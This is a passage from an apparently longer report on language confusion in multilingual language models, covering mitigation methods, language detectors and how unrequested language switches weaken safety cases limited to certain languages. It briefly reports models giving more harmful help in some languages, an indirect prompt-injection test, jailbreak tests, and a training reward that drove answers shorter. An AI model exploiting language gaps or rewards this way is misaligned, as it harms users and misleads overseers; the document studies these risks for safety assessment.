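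The gate's harm to legitimate code-switching is easier to see. Human annotators picked out places where Qwen3-8B had used English naturally in a translation, and the gate would have allowed the English in 86.7% of them and blocked it in the rest. On sentences whose human translations sometimes contain Latin letters, the gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with such letters from 46.3% to 25.9%. The human translators used them in 38.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 23.3%. Some of the lost English was presumably confusion, but some was probably useful, since the human translators used Latin letters more often than Qwen3-8B did with the gate.

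The gate can't stop a model from writing French instead of Spanish, because both use Latin script, or Thai instead of Korean, because it never masks either script. It also wouldn't have stopped the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 from answering English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic, because it doesn't mask Cyrillic or Arabic letters, and Spanish uses the same script as English.

The third exception also means that once one English word has got into an Arabic answer, the gate has to allow the next one, so it can prevent a switch but can't stop one that has started. And because the gate learns from the model's own candidates, it will tend to allow English when the model favors English from the first word, as Llama 3 often did. The gate is therefore better suited to preventing stray words and characters than whole answers in the wrong language.

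### Retraining the last layers

Training works better when it targets whole answers. Multilingual instruction tuning is the best-known method, and DeepSeek's consistency reward has a similar effect on reasoning. Tamo and colleagues asked whether a developer could get the same result by changing only a small part of the model.

The researchers first converted the hidden state after each layer into provisional words and used a language identifier to label them. In Qwen-3-32B, English was the most common language until about layer 55, when the target language began to rise. They therefore retrained only the last two layers, about 1.5 billion of the model's 32 billion parameters. The training data was about 2,000 business questions with worked reasoning in five languages, placed inside English instructions.

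Each cell of the table gives the percentage of answers in the right language, then the score on the task. The first three rows used English instructions. The last row used instructions in the target language, but the question included incorrect English answers as a distraction.

| Test | Before | All layers retrained | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8 / 57.0 | 95.0 / 87.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 |
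| General knowledge | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.9 / 78.8 | 99.6 / 74.4 |
| Reading | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 53.5 |
| Reading with distractors | 42.0 / 15.8 | 76.0 / 17.8 | 97.6 / 18.1 |

Retraining two layers kept the model in the right language at least as well as retraining all of them, apart from a trivial difference on general knowledge. The two-layer version scored 2.4 points lower in maths and 4.4 lower in general knowledge than the fully retrained one, but both scored well above the original model. Part of that gain surely comes from training on worked examples and not from the change of language. In the last row, the model nearly always wrote in the right language but still got most answers wrong.

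The researchers also retrained randomly chosen layers of Qwen, and the resulting models scored at most 1.7 on any task. They take this as proof that the choice of layers matters, but scores that low suggest that the training broke the model. A fairer comparison would be a block of middle layers trained until it worked. The consistency figures also do not count stray words, and the study does not test legitimate code-switching.

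### Penalizing wrong-language answers

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the right text but includes no wrong-language answers marked as mistakes. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) found that as two small models processed more text during pretraining, they got better at predicting both Korean answers and the same answers with foreign words mixed in.

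To supply the missing penalty, Lee and colleagues used a method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Each training example has a Korean prompt, a good answer g in Korean, and a bad answer b, here in English. The loss is:

loss = −log p(g) − λ log σ( log odds(g) − log odds(b) )

The odds of an answer are p / (1 − p), σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ weights the penalty. The first term is ordinary training on the good answer. The second term shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

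ORPO, which trains a model on good answers and penalizes bad ones, made OLMo2-7B much more consistent in Korean. At a temperature of 1.2, the share of answers with more than 90% of their sentences in Korean rose from 0.5% to 96.8%. At 0.7, it rose from 71.2% to 99.7%. Ordinary training on the good answers alone did nearly as well, so the improvement may come more from the extra Korean training data than from the penalty.

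Lee and colleagues found no significant loss on a Korean multiple-choice test, but they skipped harder reasoning tests because their models were small. Zhang and colleagues found that applying ORPO to Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy on knowledge questions from 61.4% to 57.3%. The good answers in Lee and colleagues' data contained only Korean text, which could also teach a model to avoid English terms that Korean readers expect, but they didn't measure this effect.

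Both ordinary training and ORPO adjust the whole answer even if only one word in it is wrong. *TLPO*, from Samsung SDS, adjusts only the position where the error begins. The model writes an answer, and a program finds the first wrong-language token. The program takes the 16 likeliest candidates at that position, lets the model continue each for three more tokens, and checks whether the result contains text in the wrong language. Each candidate tᵢ then gets an advantage:

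Aᵢ = p(tᵢ) × (R(tᵢ) − μ) / Z

R is the candidate's reward, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose two Korean candidates have probabilities of 30% and 10% and a Chinese one has 40%, with a reward of 1 for Korean and 0 for Chinese. Then μ is 0.5, and the advantages are 0.375, 0.125 and −0.5. Training makes the Chinese token less likely and the Korean ones more likely, in proportion to how likely they already were, so the model keeps its preference between the Korean tokens.

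The researchers compared methods on four small models and four target languages: Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. An answer is clean if it has no words in the wrong language. DPO is the preference method from the refusal experiments.

| Training | Clean answers, English allowed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Clean answers, English an error (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 58.2 |
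| Good answers only | 99.1 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 | 72.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 | 69.8 | 54.6 |
| TLPO | 99.2 | 58.1 | 77.6 | 56.2 |

With English allowed, TLPO left 0.8% of answers with an error and cost 0.3 points of accuracy. When the researchers penalized all English, it cost 2.1 points and still left English in more than a fifth of answers. Many of those words were probably legitimate abbreviations and technical terms, so the stricter rule paid more for a worse goal. (Training on good answers has identical accuracy in every test under both rules, so it was apparently the same model scored twice.)

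DPO beat ORPO in this study, but Lee and colleagues found ORPO far ahead, so the ranking seems to depend on the models and data. The study's researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a clean answer and −1 for any other. Answers kept getting shorter during training, probably because the reward favored short answers, which have fewer places to go wrong, and the researchers dropped the method.

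Keeping a model in the requested language does not make its answers safer. *TLPO* warns that toxic patterns from the original model may persist or grow stronger in the target language. The commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested gave harmful help more often when they had to write in Chinese or Hindi than in English. Training such a model to stop switching to English could make its language more consistent but its answers less safe.

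### Checking the finished answer

A company can also leave the model unchanged and run a language identifier on each answer before showing it. If the detected language isn't the one requested, the software has the model generate a new answer or withholds the old one.

Suppose a model switches language in 1% of answers, and the detector catches 95% of switches but also flags 2% of answers in the right language. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are in the wrong language. The detector catches 95 of these and misses five, or 0.05% of all answers. It also flags 198 of the other 9,900, so about two thirds of its 293 alarms are false.

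The balance depends heavily on how often the model switches:

| Switch rate | Switches caught | Switches missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 95% |
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 198 | 68% |
| 10% | 950 | 50 | 180 | 16% |

The better a model keeps to the requested language, the larger the share of alarms that are false. False alarms do little harm if the software only has the model answer again, since the 293 alarms add about 3% to the number of answers the model writes. Withholding the flagged answers does more harm, because 198 people get nothing although the model did what they asked.

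Asking again won't always work. At temperature 0, the same prompt should produce the same answer, so the second request needs a different prompt, such as one that names the language. Switches also tend to come from particular prompts, so a retry may switch again. If half of the 95 caught answers do, the detector will miss two or three of them, raising its total misses from five to about seven.

The invented detector is also better than real ones on short text. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports results for fastText trained on one set of texts and tested on two others. Its F1 score, averaged over languages, was 84.9 out of 100 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights but 16.0 on Tatoeba, a collection of mostly short example sentences. Text length may not be the only reason for the gap, but a detector that scores this low can't be trusted with a one-line reply. If the software skips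 short replies, it misses every switch in them.

The paper's false-positive rates, 0.36% on the short sentences and 0.06% on the declaration, measure the share of texts in other languages that wrongly receive a particular label, averaged over all labels. With so many labels, each one is wrongly applied to few texts. A company with Hungarian users needs to know what share of correct Hungarian answers get any other label, and that share can be far higher.

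Language detectors can wrongly flag correct replies in some languages. The bias towards Czech that Tichý and Libovický found in OpenLID and GlotLID would make a Slovak service flag many correct replies. The service could accept the Czech label too, but then it would also accept real switches into Czech. If the detector doesn't support the user's language, it may label every correct answer as a related, supported language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training dataset, cites this problem as one reason for choosing GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages, over a fastText model that covers 176.

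Most chatbots show an answer word by word as the model writes it, so a language check at the end comes after the user has read the text. The software could hold back each passage until it passes the check, but this delays the answer and gives the detector less text to judge. Checking each passage separately also creates more chances for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of passages and the errors are independent, an answer of ten passages has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

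Of these remedies, only withholding an answer can leave the user without one, and the withheld answer may have been right. Marwah and colleagues found that most of the Hindi-script answers they reviewed were right. Showing such an answer with a machine translation might serve the user better, though the translation could add errors to any the model made.

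## What does language switching do to a safety claim limited to certain languages?

A developer that has tested a chatbot only in Spanish can still argue that it is safe for a Spanish-language service. The argument goes like this:

1. The developer tested the system's answers in Spanish.
2. Those answers were safe.
3. In use, the system answers in Spanish.
4. So the system is safe in use.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the test questions resemble what users ask. Language confusion makes the third premise false. If the chatbot answers a Spanish speaker in Portuguese, the developer's Spanish tests, however good, provide no evidence about whether that answer is safe.

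Switches that a user asks for have the same effect. A model that obeys "Reply in Igbo" has stopped answering in Spanish, even though it isn't confused. Vij and colleagues give an example from the Japanese part of the joint government test. A Japanese prompt set the model up as a bank's chatbot that was allowed to discuss only the logged-in customer's account. The prompt ended with a question in Hindi about another customer's balance, and the model refused in Hindi. The refusal was correct, but a bank that had tested only Japanese answers would have had no grounds to expect it. A developer who claims that answers stay in Spanish therefore has to count every departure from Spanish, including those that would pass a test of language confusion.

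The first premise can also be false, because "tested in Spanish" often means only that the prompts were in Spanish. In the government test, one model answered Cantonese prompts almost entirely in English and Mandarin, and at most about 12% of the other model's answers were entirely in Cantonese.

### Language as a limit on a safety case

Safety engineers expect safety arguments to have limits. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, uses a standard definition under which a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats scope as one of the four parts of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope covers the system, who can use it, which changes would require an updated safety case, and any other restrictions. The paper's examples include a two-year time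 limit, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaking (attempts to get around it), and the exclusion of medical diagnosis. A list of output languages would fit among these.

Restricting output languages is harder to enforce than restricting uses. A developer can forbid medical diagnosis in its terms of use and block accounts that break the rule, but no rule for users will stop the model from switching out of Spanish. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes adapting the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions a car is designed to handle, such as certain roads and weather. A model limited to certain languages leaves its domain when it switches to another, like a car approved only for motorways that takes an exit on its own. The paper also finds that most assessments of AI systems examine general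 properties without considering operating conditions.

### Four claims that sound alike

"Safe in Spanish" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish answers are safe | Harm tests that score Spanish answers separately | How safe other answers are |
| Answers stay in Spanish | The switch rate in tasks like those in real use | How safe the remaining switched answers are |
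| A check blocks other languages | The share of this model's switches that the check catches | How safe the missed answers are |
| Every language the model may use is safe | Harm tests in each of those languages | How safe any unlisted language is |

The claim that a model's Spanish answers are safe isn't enough to justify releasing the model. The developer also needs evidence that answers in other languages are rare, that a check stops them, or that they are safe too.

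To show that Spanish answers are safe, a developer has to identify the language of every answer it scores. The developer could also tell the model to answer in Spanish during the test, as Vij and colleagues suggest for future tests. This would make the scores easier to interpret, but it would hide how often the model switches languages without the instruction, so the same test couldn't show that answers stay in Spanish. The real product would need the instruction too, or the developer would have tested a different setup from the one it released.

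Even the language of the system prompt and tool descriptions can affect safety. Nawal and colleagues translated both for four commercial models and kept everything else the same. The models then opened web pages for harmful requests 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points more often, depending on the language. A company that translates an English system prompt for its Spanish service should therefore repeat its safety tests.

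A claim about a language check depends on where the check runs. An agent can switch languages in a reply, in a remark before a tool call or in a document it writes, and a check on replies alone would miss the other two. The developer also needs to measure how many of the model's own switches the check catches, since a detector that works on full pages may fail on a one-line warning.

Testing every language a model might use isn't realistic. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) There are even more cases to test when a model can answer in a different language from the request. The 23 languages in *BabelArena*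 make 529 combinations of request language and answer language, and the two differ in 506 of them.

The forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones. Its criteria for choosing languages include the number of speakers and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weak coverage. A developer could also consider which languages its model switches into. For the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that would have put Russian, Spanish and Arabic near the top.

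### How much harm can rare switches add?

Let s be the share of answers that switch language, h_in the share of harmful answers among those in the tested language, and h_out the share among those that switched. Then:

overall harm rate = (1 − s) × h_in + s × h_out

Suppose tests show that 0.1% of Spanish answers are harmful, and 1% of all answers are in another language. The overall rate depends on what the developer knows about that 1%:

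| Switched answers | Harmful share | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as Spanish ones | 0.1% | 0.10% |
| Harmful at most 5% of the time | 5% | 0.15% |
| Nothing known | Up to 100% | Up to 1.1% |

The last row shows the worst case, not a prediction that every switched answer will be harmful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* assumes that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise, so a developer with no evidence about switched answers has to allow for the worst. Here that makes the upper limit on harm 11 times as high as the rate in Spanish.

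The real rate is probably much lower. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, telling commercial models to answer harmful requests in another language raised the share of harmful answers by about a seventh. If switched answers were worse than Spanish ones by the same proportion, the overall rate in the example would rise only from 0.1% to 0.1001%. We can't assume unrequested switches have the same effect, but the comparison suggests most of the 1.1% reflects missing evidence rather than known danger.

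Even rough evidence about how often switched answers are harmful can therefore greatly raise the switch rate a developer can accept. Suppose the developer wants to keep the overall harm rate below 0.2%. With no information about switched answers, it must show that the model switches in no more than 0.1% of answers. If it can show that at most 5% of switched answers are harmful, a switch rate of 2% is low enough.

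Blocking switched answers can support as strong a safety claim as testing them. If 1% of answers switch languages and a check blocks 95% of those, about 0.05% of all answers are untested switches that reach the user. Even if all of these are harmful, they add no more harm than letting every switched answer through when 5% of switched answers are harmful. In both cases, about 0.15% of all answers are harmful, including those that didn't switch.

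The formula works only if s and h_out use the same definition of a switch. Counting every answer that contains stray foreign characters gives a high switch rate, but most of those answers will be otherwise normal. Counting only answers entirely in another language gives a lower switch rate, but the harmful share among them could be higher. A developer who combined the low switch rate from the second method with the low harm rate from the first would underestimate the risk.

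### How many answers does a developer have to check?

If a model switches at a rate s, the chance of finding no switches in n independent answers is (1 − s)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians often set this chance to 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a developer that checks 3,000 answers and finds no switch can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. That would just meet the target in the example where the developer knows nothing about switched answers. A single switch in those 3,000 answers would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the developer would need to check about 4,700 answers in total, with no further switches, to bring it back to 0.1%.

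Most published tests are too small to rule out rare switches. Nine of the languages in the Language Confusion Benchmark have about 100 prompts each, so even a perfect score in one of them is compatible with a switch rate of 3%. *BabelArena* has 2,097 runs per model and language. If none of those runs contained a switch and all were independent, the upper limit on the switch rate would be 0.14%. If the three attempts at each task always had the same outcome, there would be only 699 independent results, and the limit would be 0.43%.

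These limits also assume that the detector finds every switch. If it finds only half of them, a clean result on 3,000 answers supports a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

A large sample doesn't make up for testing the wrong prompts. A developer who collected 3,000 clean answers to trivia questions would still know little about how the model responds to someone in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about a different test. The researchers gave the model very hard hacking problems and checked whether it would attack parts of the test software outside its assigned target. It never did, but OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use.

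### When switches cluster on hard prompts

An average switch rate can look reassuring even if the switches are concentrated in the most dangerous conversations. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are about self-harm, and that 100 answers switch language. Suppose also that 20% of the switched answers about self-harm are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the other switched answers. (These numbers are invented.)

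| | Switches spread evenly | Half of switches in self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Overall switch rate | 1% | 1% |
| Switch rate in self-harm conversations | 1% | 50% |
| Switched answers about self-harm | 1 | 50 |
| Other switched answers | 99 | 50 |
| Expected harmful switched answers | 0.3 | 10 |

Both cases have the same overall switch rate, but the second has over 30 times as many harmful switched answers. To estimate h_out, a developer therefore needs to examine the answers in which its model switches languages. Testing on a general set of Russian prompts would give the wrong number if the model switches into Russian mostly in conversations about suicide.

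The planning results in *BabelArena* show that switches cluster by task. It is less clear whether they also cluster on dangerous topics. The self-harm conversation in which an early Claude model answered in Russian shows that switches can happen on such topics, but not that they are more common there.

A developer can measure the switch rate separately for each sensitive topic, but this takes many more answers. If 1% of a 3,000-answer sample is about self-harm, only 30 answers are relevant, and finding no switch among them is compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers about self-harm.

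### Long runs

A low switch rate per step can become a high rate per task. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of switching at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one switch in 40 steps is:

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep this chance below 1%, the rate per step would have to be no more than about 0.025%. Showing that with the rule of three takes about 12,000 clean steps, or 300 clean runs of 40 steps.

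Counting whole runs is better because steps aren't independent. Once a model has written a sentence in English, it may continue in English. Suppose 0.5% of steps are in the wrong language, but the errors come in stretches of ten steps. Only about 2% of runs would then have a switch, though a much larger part of each affected run would be in the wrong language. A rate measured on first replies could also be too low for a long conversation, since *SEATauBench* found more wrong-language turns later on.

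OpenAI already reports some other risks across repeated attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. In another test, by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model read. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 8.5%, which would be about 0.6% per attack if all attacks were independent and equally likely to work. A developer could similarly report the share of 40-step tasks with at least one language switch.

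### What if most switches go into English?

Developers have usually tested their models most thoroughly in English, so a switch into English may move the output from a poorly tested language to a well-tested one. In *BabelArena*, 91.2% of the labelled switches went into English.

In the example where 1% of answers switch language and the developer knows nothing about those answers, the overall harm rate could be as high as 1.1%. If 91.2% of the switches are into English, where 0.1% of answers are harmful, and nothing is known about the rest, the formula gives an upper limit of only 0.19%. This is a strong objection to treating the harm rate after every switch as unknown.

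Language switching doesn't help a company that has tested its product only in English, because any switch away from English is into a language the company hasn't tested. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English into other languages. The 91.2% figure also won't apply to every model and language. In the government test, when one model didn't answer in Cantonese, it usually answered in Mandarin.

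An accurate English passage can still put a reader who doesn't know English at risk. Suppose a Khmer-speaking parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child. The chatbot gives the dose in Khmer and then warns in English not to exceed four doses a day. A judge who reads both languages would call the answer safe, but the parent can't read the warning. English safety tests don't measure this harm, because they check what an answer says and not whether its reader can understand it. The short English remarks that were common in *BabelArena* would not cause such harm if a reader missed them.

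A Thai company might employ moderators who read Thai and use a filter that looks for dangerous Thai phrases. Both could miss a harmful passage in English. But a company whose filter works best in English may catch harm better after a switch to English. In the Swahili part of the government test, the judge model failed to recognize an answer as a refusal even though it began with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

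A developer can't assume that a filter works equally well in every language the underlying model can handle. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a pair of open models that classify content according to a written policy. It gives results for general knowledge questions in 14 languages, but OpenAI notes that these results come from a chat setting and don't directly measure how well the models classify content. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both make safety worse outside English.

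Ordinary English safety tests use English requests, so they don't cover English answers to requests in other languages. When a model answers a Swahili request in English, it may have misunderstood the request or failed to recognize that it was harmful. The Kenyan team in the government test reported a Swahili request that got an English answer, while the same request in English got a clearer refusal with legal reasons. This is one example and could be due to chance.

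Nawal and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the language of the request matters separately from the language of the answer, since commercial models opened more pages for harmful requests in Igbo before they had written any answer. But the researchers didn't test how safe the answers would be if models had to answer Igbo requests in English.

This uncertainty weakens the objection but does not refute it. If 5% of English answers to non-English requests were harmful, the upper limit in the example would rise from 0.19% to 0.23%, still far below 1.1%. Testing this one combination would therefore be worthwhile for almost any multilingual product.

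A switch into English is least worrying when users read English, reviewers and filters cover English output, and the developer has tested English answers to requests in the users' own languages. A support service for bilingual staff in Nairobi could meet all three conditions. In a service whose users read only Khmer, the same switch could leave them unable to read a warning.

### What developers report about answer languages

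Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes Claude as "typically responding in the same language as the user's input" and notes that quality varies by language. "Typically" is reasonable for a general reader, but a safety case would need to state how often Claude does this.

Anthropic tested how the model responds to harmful prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. It reports only combined results for the seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses were harmless, and on Claude.ai, which uses a system prompt, 99.53% were harmless. The listed languages are those of the prompts, so the figures don't measure how safe the model is when it answers in a particular language.

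The closer a combined score is to 100%, the less any one language can fall below it. If each of the seven languages had the same number of prompts, then at the extreme, 94.67% could mean that six languages scored 100% and one scored only 62.7%, though their scores may have been similar. At 99.53%, under the same assumption, no language could have scored below 96.7%. The Claude.ai result is therefore fairly reassuring for prompts in all seven languages, even without separate scores.

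OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's tests on harmful requests and jailbreaks without naming the languages of the prompts or answers. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, includes an automated test of "multilingual safety", but gives the result only as a change from the previous model across several languages. That figure doesn't show how safe either model was, or whether one language improved while another got worse.

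Industry guidance asks for more detail than this. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, and by dialect or script where relevant. It also recommends checking judge models in each language before relying on them. But the guidance treats language mainly as something that varies in the prompt. It lists five patterns of failure:

- translating a forbidden request into a low-resource language
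- mixing languages in a prompt
- writing a request in a different script
- hiding instructions in foreign-language documents
- misjudging harm because of cultural differences

The list doesn't include models that change language unasked. A developer could follow the guidance, publish a separate safety score for each prompt language, and still not know which languages the answers were in. Vij and colleagues came closer to addressing this. The Japanese team, which had got many English answers to Japanese prompts, called for clearer rules for evaluating mixed-language outputs.

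Developers could also monitor the language of answers after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recommends tracking whether the claims in a safety case remain true in use and updating the case when the system changes significantly. For a Spanish service, this would mean regularly checking a sample of answers and remeasuring the switch rate after any retraining. Refusal training made one small Llama model much worse at answering in the user's language, so an update meant to improve safety could invalidate the claim that a model's answers stay in Spanish.
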